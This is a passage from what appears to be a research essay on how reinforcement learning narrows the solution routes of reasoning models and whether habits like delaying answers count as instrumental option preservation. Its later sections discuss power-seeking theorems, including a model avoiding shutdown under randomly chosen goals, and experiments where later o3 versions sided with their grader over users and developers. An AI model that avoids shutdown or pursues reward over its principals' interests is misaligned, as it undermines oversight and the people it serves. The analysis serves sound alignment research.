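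Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, accuracy rose by a factor of 5.6 while coverage fell by two-thirds. Zhou and Li describe the rise in accuracy as more than fiftyfold, which fits their figures only when measured from step 25. In the GRPO run, accuracy more than tripled and coverage fell by 43%.

Coverage in the PPO run first rose from 0.097 to 0.337. The base model seldom wrote an answer in the required format, so early training made many solutions visible for the first time. Coverage then fell to 0.111, about the same as the base model's. The run therefore shows that later training closed routes that early training had opened or made readable, but not that the final model has fewer routes than the base model.

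Coverage fell from 0.564 at step 50 to 0.286 at step 275 even on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps. The model could solve another 33 puzzles at step 50, but at step 275 it solved none of them, even with 2,048 responses each. These 33 are weaker evidence of lost routes, because none of the final model's 320 regular responses to them contained a readable answer.

To locate the loss, Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by a solver program and measured the probability each checkpoint assigned to them. From step 25 to step 275 of the PPO run, the log-probability of the opening fell by 4.50 nats per token, which is a factor of about 90 in probability, while that of the rest fell by 0.28. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token. The ratio between the drops is smaller for whole segments because the opening is short. In the PPO run, the opening lost 8.5 nats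 in total and the rest lost 3.1.

They then wrote the opening themselves, for example "Let me try: 4 \*", and counted how often the model completed a solution in that family.

| Checkpoint | Without the opening | With the opening |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 0.009 | 0.113 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.018 | 0.212 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.104 | 0.188 |

Some increase from the first column to the second is inevitable, because only the first requires the model to choose the family. Comparing the result with chance is a better test of skill. After a given opening, only about 7% of the possible arithmetic paths reach the target, so 0.212 is roughly three times the chance rate. The second column also rises during training in both runs, so the models became better at completing these openings even as they became less likely to choose them.

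When given the right opening, the PPO model could still complete some routes it had stopped taking. It had used 28 families regularly at step 50 but never in 320 responses at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening of one of these families, an average of 53% of the model's attempts reached a solution in that family at step 275, compared with 48% at step 50. In a broader set of 276 unused families, only 8.7% of attempts succeeded on average, so the model would usually fail on many of the routes it never takes.

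Narrowing also doesn't always reduce accuracy. At step 450 of the GRPO run, the model found a valid solution of any kind in 43.4% of responses when it chose its own opening, but in only 35.4% when Zhou and Li chose one. The model had learned to choose openings from which it succeeded more often. But better choices of opening explain only part of the gain in accuracy. For the PPO run, Zhou and Li attribute 34.5% of the increase in success after step 50 to changes in access and 65.5% to better execution.

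### Reopening the routes

If training removes routes mainly at the start of a response, changing how the model begins should recover more of them than changing how it ends. Zhou and Li tried several methods on the final PPO model, with 64 responses to each of 100 puzzles.

| Method | Accuracy | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 27.8% | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different method | 28.2% | 0.125 |
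| Force a different first operator | 28.6% | 0.104 |
| Mix in step-50 token scores, answer only | 26.9% | 0.105 |
| Mix in step-50 token scores, reasoning only | 27.7% | 0.124 |
| Raise the sampling temperature to 1.0 | 26.4% | 0.127 |
| Average layers 20–28 with step 50 | 30.5% | 0.152 |
| Draw half the responses from step 50 | 16.1% | 0.211 |

Averaging some of the model's layers with their earlier versions raised coverage by 37% without a loss of accuracy. Drawing half the responses from the earlier checkpoint recovered the most solutions, but those responses were usually wrong. The other differences are small. Asking for a different method and mixing scores during the reasoning raised coverage by almost the same amount (0.014 and 0.013). Zhou and Li count the first as a failure and the second as a success, but the main difference is that the second estimate is more certain.

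They also divided the attempts evenly among the openings that could lead to a solution. This raised the final model's coverage by 0.077 over ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens. It made no difference at step 50, when the model still varied its openings by itself. The method needs a solver that already knows which openings work, so it is more a test of what the model can still do than a practical remedy.

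### Training that keeps more breadth

For ordinary mathematics problems, no program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li used the first calculation in each response as a stand-in for the opening. They averaged the results over six benchmarks, with 64 responses per problem.

| Model with 7 billion parameters | Accuracy | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
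| Qwen2.5, after reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| OLMo-3, after supervised training | 44.7% | 78.1% | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3, after preference training | 50.8% | 78.4% | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3, after reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 82.8% | 1.14 |

In one word problem, the task is to find how many cookies Henry baked last year, given how many are left now. The Qwen base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct responses. After reinforcement learning, it never did so in 64 attempts and mostly set up an equation instead. OLMo-3, after its reinforcement learning, answered correctly in all 64 attempts and worked backwards in 6 of them.

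OLMo-3 had gone through supervised and preference training before reinforcement learning, whereas the Qwen model started reinforcement learning from its base version. The two differ in data and many other details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Still, it shows that accuracy can rise by ten points in the last stage of training with only a modest loss of variety.

In a more controlled test, also on Countdown, Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the GRPO run's starting model, on worked examples with between one and eight solutions per puzzle. Accuracy was 12.0% and coverage 0.471 with one solution per puzzle, compared with 33.3% and 0.709 with four solutions and the larger of two training sets. The final GRPO model reached 42.9% accuracy but only 0.268 coverage. Learning to solve the puzzles therefore doesn't by itself require narrowing the range of routes.

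Breadth gained this way may not last. When Zhou and Li continued training the four-solution model with GRPO for 500 steps, the entropy of its responses fell to 0.085 nats. They don't report its coverage after this training, but such low entropy suggests that the narrowing had returned.

### Forking tokens

Most tokens in a response are nearly certain, and the choice between routes depends on the few that aren't. Researchers call these forking tokens and usually identify them by their high entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) trained models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. On six benchmarks, this worked at least as well as training on every token. Training on the other 80% reduced the models' overall entropy considerably. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) reports large gains from updating only 10% of tokens, selected by how distinctive their probability distributions were.

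*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that high entropy doesn't always mean a close decision. If one token has a probability of 0.6 and 400 others have 0.001 each, the entropy is about 3.1 nats, although there is a clear favourite. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is only 0.69 nats, although neither is favoured. The paper therefore uses the margin between the two most probable tokens, which is 0.599 in the first case and 0 in the second.

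Even a close decision may not matter. "So" and "Thus" can be equally likely and lead to the same calculation. *CreditFilter* (2026) therefore separates how likely a fork is from what it changes. The fork probability is 1 − Σp², the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ. The fork consequence reflects how the choice affects the probability of ending with a correct answer, which is how the start of this section measured a prefix's worth. A choice between "So" and "Thus" can have a fork probability of 0.5 and no consequence. The openings A and B in the earlier example have the same fork probability but a large consequence, because the success rates after them are 0.9 and 0.3.

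In Countdown, the opening affects the route more than any other fork. A method that keeps entropy high everywhere might preserve a lot of variety in wording and still let the range of openings narrow.

### Entropy collapse

During reinforcement learning, the entropy of a model's token probabilities often falls to a very low level, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes this mainly to reinforcing tokens with a positive advantage, those in responses that scored above their group's average. This agrees with the sampling account of Lochab and colleagues, in which a sampled response that succeeds becomes more likely to be sampled again. *Revisiting Entropy* also links more severe collapse to poorer calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

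However, a model's entropy can fall without it losing correct routes. If it stops making mistakes, it produces fewer kinds of response, even if it uses its correct solutions as evenly as before. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successful and failed responses to the same questions for 12 trained models. The failed responses had higher token-level entropy in all 12, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. Some of the entropy that training removes may therefore come from failed responses.

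Adding randomness doesn't reliably restore routes either. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that a higher sampling temperature delays the collapse without preventing it. Zhou and Li tried 20 combinations of sampling settings on their final PPO model, with temperatures up to 2.0. The best coverage was 0.194, below the 0.337 at step 50, and accuracy at that setting fell to 23.8%.

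### Counting solutions without counting wording

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the problems with entropy by letting a program identify each solution. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task, including Countdown, graph colouring and short Python programs. The program checks whether a response is correct and which solution it contains, ignoring the wording.

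A count of distinct correct solutions would rise with accuracy even if the model's preferences among them stayed the same. The measure is therefore the chance that two correct responses contain different solutions, which is 1 − Σq², where q is each solution's share of the correct responses. It is 0.5 for two equally common solutions and 0.18 for a 90 to 10 split.

For Qwen2.5-3B, this measure fell after training in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and the five kinds of task. It fell most in Python, where the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterwards.

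Some much stronger models also show little variety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured 128 graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts, but its eight attempts at each graph produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Asking 512 times did not recover most of the missing solutions. The tests didn't include an earlier version of the same model, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the lack of variety.

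### Paying for variety

If the usual objective doesn't favor any route over another, a developer who wants the model to use several has to change the training. Lochab and colleagues prove that using all correct answers equally gives the highest guaranteed success rate when one doesn't know which answers will later fail. For example, if a problem has four correct answers and one later stops working, a model that uses all four equally still succeeds at least 75% of the time, while a model that always gives the same answer may drop to 0%.

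This is a sound argument for keeping options open, but it depends on a risk that ordinary training doesn't include. The method, UCPO, adds a penalty for using correct solutions unevenly. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it raised pass@64 by up to 10 points, while single-response accuracy stayed competitive.

d'Aliberti and colleagues instead keep one example of every correct solution the model has found and train on all of them equally often. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, this nearly doubled both pass@8 and the effective number of solutions in comparison with Dr. GRPO. They also removed an option from some tasks after the model had answered, such as one colour or one ingredient. Models trained with the stored examples were more likely to have a valid alternative among their eight answers. A penalty for leaving the initial model could preserve variety too, but on average it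 cost more accuracy. In two kinds of task, where the initial model was already varied, the penalty worked better.

Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, leave the model's parameters unchanged and train several short sequences of numbers that go before the prompt. They give extra reward if a classifier can tell from a response which sequence produced it. This pushes the sequences towards different ways of reasoning. Pass@4 was up to 11.6 points higher than with standard training.

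Other methods change the target that the model should match. Huang and colleagues penalise changes in the proportions among correct responses, which leaves the model freer to abandon incorrect ones. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes narrowing to the direction in which most methods measure divergence. That direction lets a model do well by matching one part of the target closely. The opposite direction penalises the model for missing any part, but it is harder to use because it requires samples from the target itself.

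### Evidence against a general narrowing

Reinforcement learning can also open routes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A substantial fraction became solvable during training, although more and more other problems stopped being solvable as training continued. Updating the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level. Updating on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the declines tended to be larger for problems the model already solved more often.

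This fits the early part of the PPO run, in which accuracy, pass@256 and coverage all rose until step 50. It also fits OLMo-3, whose pass@64 increased during reinforcement learning. Narrowing seems most likely when training keeps reinforcing solutions to problems the model can already solve, and it may be slight when the model starts with varied solutions.

Training can thus raise a model's success rate while making it stop using routes it could still complete. The PPO model stopped using those 28 openings, even though about half of its attempts still succeeded when Zhou and Li supplied one of them. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning generally teaches models to preserve options. An outcome reward depends only on whether each response reaches a correct answer, so an unused second route does not increase it. Where several routes survived, there was usually a more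 specific reason, such as a varied starting model, a penalty for moving away from that model, or an added reward for variety.

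## Judging whether a reasoning habit is instrumental option preservation

A reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to keep unused routes available from one response to the next. It could still teach habits that keep answers open within a single response. Such a habit counts as instrumental option preservation if it meets three conditions:

- Openness: the habit keeps possible, or keeps likely, an outcome that the alternative would rule out.
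- Usefulness: keeping that outcome open raises the expected reward over a stated range of problems or reward functions.
- Cause: training reinforced the habit, or the model chose it, because of that effect.

### Applying the three conditions to text

How likely the model is to end with each answer is a more useful measure of openness than whether it can still reach that answer. Every answer stays reachable until the model answers or reaches its length limit, so almost nothing in a chain of thought would satisfy or violate a test of reachability alone. In the earlier example with two candidate answers, further reasoning points to B in 42% of cases, and a model that holds its answer back ends with B that often. A model that first writes "the answer is A", and has a stickiness of 0.6, ends with B in only 17% of cases.

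Whether a reasoning habit is useful depends on the range of goals considered. For a model trained on Countdown, the natural range is the set of puzzles, each with its own correct equations. Training used these rewards, whether we call them a single goal or thousands of reward functions. This makes the range much narrower than the one in the instrumental convergence thesis, and more informative about the model than a count of how many permuted rewards favor the habit.

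Cause is the hardest condition to check, because reinforcement learning also spreads habits that accompany success without causing it. Suppose 40% of a model's responses contain the word "wait", and these succeed 70% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. If an update weights each response by its reward, the share containing "wait" rises to 0.28/0.58, or 48%. It rises by the same amount whether the word helps the model find mistakes or just tends to occur in responses that were careful anyway.

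*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. In the example, the covariance between "wait" and reward is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048, and dividing by the average reward of 0.58 gives the rise of about 8 points. The paper reports experiments that trained a very small policy with GRPO, keeping the reward function the same in every run but varying how strongly a trait correlated with the quality of the actions. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with reward and rarer when it correlated negatively, and the equation closely matched both changes. A rise during training is therefore not enough to show that a habit meets the condition about cause.

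### Looser and stricter views

One could drop that condition and call a habit instrumental whenever it keeps answers open and helps across many problems. The definition Turner and colleagues use supports this looser view, since it requires only that an action help achieve an objective. But a habit that helps by coincidence predicts little about new situations. If a model writes "wait" only because it is imitating its training text, it will also write "wait" where nothing remains to be decided, and may fail to pause where a pause would help.

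A stricter view requires the model to represent the options and to act because of them, as a traveller buys a refundable ticket because she may have to cancel. There is little evidence that reasoning models do this. The ChainSearch experiments found information about the remaining options in a model's activations, but the model may not use it to decide what to write.

The strict view also excludes cases that most people would call instrumental. A bird can store food without representing the coming winter. Birds store food because the habit kept earlier birds alive and so became common. For trained models, it seems better to accept either an explicit choice or a history of this kind, provided there is evidence of the history.

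### Experiments on reasoning habits

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) comes closest to providing that evidence. It compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B under the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, and Qwen improved far more. Even before this training, Qwen often verified its results and backtracked, which Llama rarely did. The study also looked at subgoal setting and backward chaining, which means working back from the target.

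A small amount of fine-tuning on examples of these habits let the Llama model catch up during reinforcement learning. Examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens did not help. The habits therefore contributed something beyond correct answers and extra length.

When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and the other two less common. We would expect this selective growth if training reinforced habits for their effects, although hitchhiking could also produce it. According to the paper, however, which habits grow probably depends heavily on the task. Countdown is unusually well suited to trial and error because a model can test a candidate equation in a few tokens.

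Neither result shows which effect of backtracking or verification mattered. Both habits could help by supplying information or correcting mistakes, without keeping open any answer that would otherwise have been lost.

### Verdicts on six habits

| Habit | Does it keep answers open? | Does it raise reward? | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying the answer | Yes, if the model is sticky | If reasoning beats the first guess and tokens are cheap | The calculation has to come first |
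| Listing hypotheses | Perhaps, as a reminder | Plausibly | Unknown |
| Hedging | Only if it reduces stickiness | Not directly, if the grader wants one answer | Imitation |
| Backtracking | No, it uses answers that are already open | Yes on Countdown | Imitation, then reinforcement |
| Checking | No, it supplies information | Yes, where the model can detect and fix mistakes | Imitation, then reinforcement |
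| Writing at length | No, it uses up room | Sometimes | Useful steps, habits carried over from other problems, and the loss function |

Delaying the answer is the strongest candidate for instrumental option preservation. It meets the openness condition whenever the model tends to stick with an answer once it has written one, and it is useful when further reasoning is more reliable than the first guess. But most delay can be explained more simply: the model has not finished computing the answer. Human solutions also tend to put the answer last, so imitation would produce the same order. The option value of waiting probably shrinks as models improve, since reasoning models have recovered from mistakes in their own text much more often than other models.

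Listing hypotheses, as in "it is either A or B", may make the model more likely to return to B after A fails, though B was reachable without the list. One could test this by deleting the list from the prefix and counting how often B still comes up. A list can also help by dividing a problem into easier cases, and textbooks are full of such lists, so finding them in a model's reasoning is weak evidence of option preservation. Trying out one candidate may even make the model less likely to reach the others, since commitment rose sharply around the first trial assignment in puzzles with several solutions.

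The case is weaker for hedging. A grader that accepts a single answer gives no extra reward for "probably A" and will usually mark "A or B" as wrong. Other reward schemes can favour hedging. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, a model that is less than 50% sure should decline to answer. But declining ends the response, so it avoids a loss without preserving any options. Hedging could still preserve options if a model were less likely to stay with A after writing "tentatively A" than after "the answer is A", which one could test by swapping the two phrases in the same prefix. DeepSeek-R1's habit of expressing doubts after its answer has stabilised fits imitation better, although some of those doubts may lead to real checks.

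Backtracking uses options that the text has left open anyway. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces greatly reduced one model's failure to correct itself, so imitation can establish the habit. Reinforcement learning can then make it more common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls one such pattern "rich-get-richer", in which what the model already does at the start of reinforcement learning strongly shapes which behaviours grow. Common habits have an advantage simply because they are sampled more often, as common solutions do.

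A model can also change direction too often. Suppose each approach to a problem takes 1,000 tokens to complete, and the limit is 3,000. A model that completes each approach before starting the next can complete three. A model that starts a new approach every 500 tokens and never returns to an old one will start six and complete none. The second model keeps more hypotheses open but solves nothing, so it fails the usefulness condition.

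Checking is instrumental in the ordinary sense, but it provides information rather than options. It is useful only if the model can still change its answer afterwards, so it depends on options remaining open.

Writing at length has the weakest case for being instrumental option preservation. Each extra token leaves less room for everything else, and responses can grow even when none of them earns a reward. Placeholder tokens also failed in the Countdown study, which is evidence against the idea that length helps regardless of content.

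### An experiment that could decide the matter

The value of delaying an answer, s(q − p), depends on stickiness and on how much reasoning improves on the first guess. The explanations imply different results when an experimenter varies these quantities and the penalty per token.

Suppose a model answers a set of questions correctly 60% of the time when it responds immediately and 90% of the time when it first reasons for 1,000 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the experimenter fine-tunes it on examples, half of which give a provisional answer before the reasoning. The model then gives and omits provisional answers often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen either habit.

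The experimenter can set stickiness at three levels:

- The grader accepts only the first answer, so a provisional answer is binding and s is effectively 1.
- The grader accepts the last answer, and the software hides any provisional answer from the model while it continues, so s is about 0.
- The grader accepts the last answer and the provisional answer stays visible, so s is whatever it is for that model.

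A second set of questions would include obscure facts, on which accuracy stays at 60% however long the model reasons. Each token could carry a penalty of 0, 0.0001 or 0.0005. On the questions where reasoning helps, using 1,000 tokens at the highest penalty would lower the score for reasoning first from 0.9 to 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 for answering at once.

| Explanation | Provisional answers before reasoning | Length of reasoning |
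|---|---|---|
| Option preservation | Become rarer as s rises, but only where reasoning helps | Follows the value of reasoning at the given price |
| Need for computation | Equally common at every level of s | Longer where reasoning helps, shorter as the price rises |
| Imitation | Stay near their starting rate everywhere | Stays near its starting level everywhere |
| Side effect of the loss | Do not depend on s | Can grow even where reasoning cannot help, and changes with the algorithm |

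If provisional answers disappeared when they were binding, this would show that training can produce option preservation, but not that ordinary training does. The condition with natural stickiness is the important one for ordinary training, and the effect there may be small. With s = 0.1, holding back is worth only 0.03 per question, which could easily be hidden by the random drift that narrows a model's solutions. The experiment would therefore need many runs per condition, and preferably several models with different measured values of s.

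It could also test the stricter view. After training, the experimenter would tell the model in the prompt that the grading rule had changed, for example that the first answer now counted. A model that represents its options should start holding back without further training, while one with only a reinforced habit should carry on as before, at least until new rewards change it. A failure to adapt would be less informative than a success, because the model may have misunderstood the instruction.

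### From optimal policies to trained ones

The power-seeking theorems might still predict such habits if training had the symmetries they require. Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument by treating a training process as a function from reward functions to policies. The process is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some fixed permutation of the rewards turns every case in which it favours the first set into one in which it favours the second.

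Turner and Tadepalli's example is Montezuma's Revenge with rewards for the items the agent holds at the end. A policy might stay in the first room because the key there earns more reward than a sword a few rooms away. If the experimenter then swaps the two rewards, an algorithm that can find the sword will train a policy that leaves. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too little to get out of the first room, so rewards outside that room can't affect what it learns. Go-Explore searches much more widely, and they expect it to be more retargetable. They speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, which would make power-seeking tendencies more likely as algorithms improve.

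GRPO has the same problem with almost every permuted reward on token strings as DQN has in the first room. If a model gives each token of a particular 100-token string a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole string is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. When only that string earns a reward, every sampled response scores 0, all the advantages are 0, and the model does not change. Knowing that a large majority of reward functions favour one set of strings therefore doesn't help predict what GRPO will train a model to do.

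GRPO can be retargeted among answers that the model sometimes writes. If the grader starts to accept 25 instead of 24, training can shift the model's equations to match. But both answers remain reachable after either of two ordinary opening tokens, so the theorem doesn't predict a preference for either opening. Better exploration would widen the range of answers without changing this. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less concerning than retargetability over final outcomes. A reward on whole strings involves the less concerning kind, because a finished string is a record of the model's actions.

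### Goals that fit the training data

A model might learn a goal that differs from the training reward. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

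They assume that training picks a goal from this set at random, then place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down. Shutting down gives its reward once, while the agent can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay from the next step onwards is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its reward. Shutdown is therefore the best choice only if its reward is at least 10 times that state's reward. Swapping the two rewards then makes shutdown the worse choice. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 90% if there are nine.

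| What the proof requires | Does it hold for a single text response? |
|---|---|
| The model learns a goal | Open |
| Training picks the goal at random from the compatible set | No, judging by how models generalise |
| Finitely many states and actions | Yes, because of the length limit |
| No negative rewards | Yes for rewards of 1 and 0, but not with a price on tokens |
| A high discount factor | Yes, it is usually 1 |
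| No training state is reachable from the new one | Yes, for any new prompt |
| The agent can return to some state again and again | No, because a prefix only grows |

The last row alone makes n equal to 0, so the theorem gives no prediction. One could replace it with the count of strings after the stop token, which also favours continuing under most reward functions. The random choice of goal would still be a problem.

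Each prefix contains its prompt, so no prefix from training can occur in a response to a new prompt. The training data therefore don't limit how a compatible goal ranks the responses to a new puzzle. A goal that rewards correct equations on the training puzzles and arbitrary strings on all others fits the data as well as one that rewards correct equations everywhere. Since there are far more arbitrary strings than correct equations, a model with a goal chosen at random from the compatible ones would almost always write gibberish on a new puzzle. Yet the PPO model that Zhou and Li trained solved new Countdown puzzles in about a third of its attempts, so what it learned was not a uniformly random draw from everything compatible with the data.

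*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers more direct evidence on how trained agents generalise. It studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the agents in over 250 environments outside the training distribution. Salient features helped drive the agents' behaviour, which again suggests a strong bias towards some goals. Krakovna and Kramar call their random choice a simplifying assumption and hope later work will relax it.

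### Thorstad's objections and the reset

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raises five challenges to using such theorems in arguments about existential risk. Three of them also help in judging reasoning habits.

The theorems are weaker than the argument needs, because showing that agents keep options open does not show that they will pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that Gallow's results also support this, since weak assumptions yield a tendency to preserve options but not to acquire power. The gap between preserving options and acquiring power is especially wide in a chain of thought that starts afresh with every problem, because delaying an answer brings no advantage on the next one.

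Thorstad also objects that the models make artificial agents both very wise and very foolish, because the agents can outmanoeuvre humanity but their cognition resembles simple reinforcement learning. He therefore distinguishes what training rewards from what the trained system optimises internally, if it optimises anything. In a chain of thought, the optimal policy is uninformative because it already has the answer.

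The remaining relevant challenge is that the theorems barely account for the people who design the system. Thorstad wants to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and those choices matter a great deal for reasoning habits. A developer can make holding back an answer worth 0.3 or nothing by changing which answer the grader reads, and a large enough penalty per token removes the reason to delay. This also bears on Thorstad's durability challenge, that some of the modelled threats have simple technical fixes. His point about agents that lack moral understanding has little bearing on where a Countdown response places its answer.

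### When reward is not the model's goal

Turner and Tadepalli add a footnote that weakens the connection between the theorems and trained models. It refers to a 2022 essay in which Turner argued that a trained network need not pursue reward. In methods such as GRPO, training uses reward to adjust the network's parameters. Those adjustments shape how the network behaves in new situations, but do not guarantee that it will seek reward there. This is partly why Turner concluded in 2023 that the early theorems were irrelevant to alignment in practice.

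The argument applies fully to text that starts afresh with every problem. The reset clears the prefix but not the parameters, so a habit can carry over from one puzzle to the next. The condition about cause therefore concerns how training changed the parameters. A model could meet it without having any goal, and a model that pursued reward could still fail it if its delays had another cause.

Experiments on whether training makes models pursue reward have had mixed results so far. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. The researchers trained each version on synthetic documents describing a conflict between the preferences of its grader and those of its users or developers. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method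 on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in size and training, so both results may be right.

A model that sought reward would also have a reason to delay its answer if it couldn't change an early one, but only for the sake of the response it was writing.

### Why varied training favours general habits

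*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It can be used to study how habits spread without assuming that models are optimal. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

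As a simplified example, suppose a task-specific trick gains 0.1 in log-odds from each update on its own task, while a general habit gains 0.02 from each update on any task. After 100 updates on one task, the trick has gained 10 and the habit 2. If the 100 updates are instead split equally among ten tasks, each task's trick gains only 1, while the habit still gains 2.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion about reward-seeking with a toy model. Reward-seeking reasoning that is rarer at the start needs more varied training to dominate. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

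Checking and delaying an answer are general habits in this sense, because they can help with mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Varied training could therefore make them common even if each is only slightly useful on any one task. This is a better reason to expect shared habits in reasoning models than the count of permuted rewards, since it concerns rewards that developers actually use. But a habit can be general without preserving options. Arithmetic doesn't keep answers open, yet a commenter on *Physics of RL* remarks that it probably generalises well too, without being a form of reward-seeking.

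Mixed training could also carry a habit into a setting where it no longer preserves options. In Sokoban, reasoning before a push can prevent the model from making the puzzle unsolvable, so reinforcement could favour caution because it preserves options. If the model then delayed its answers in Countdown as well, the delay would stem from a habit reinforced for preserving options, but it might not preserve any there. To test for this, one could train one group of models on games with irreversible moves and another on versions that allow undoing, then compare how often each group gives provisional answers in Countdown.
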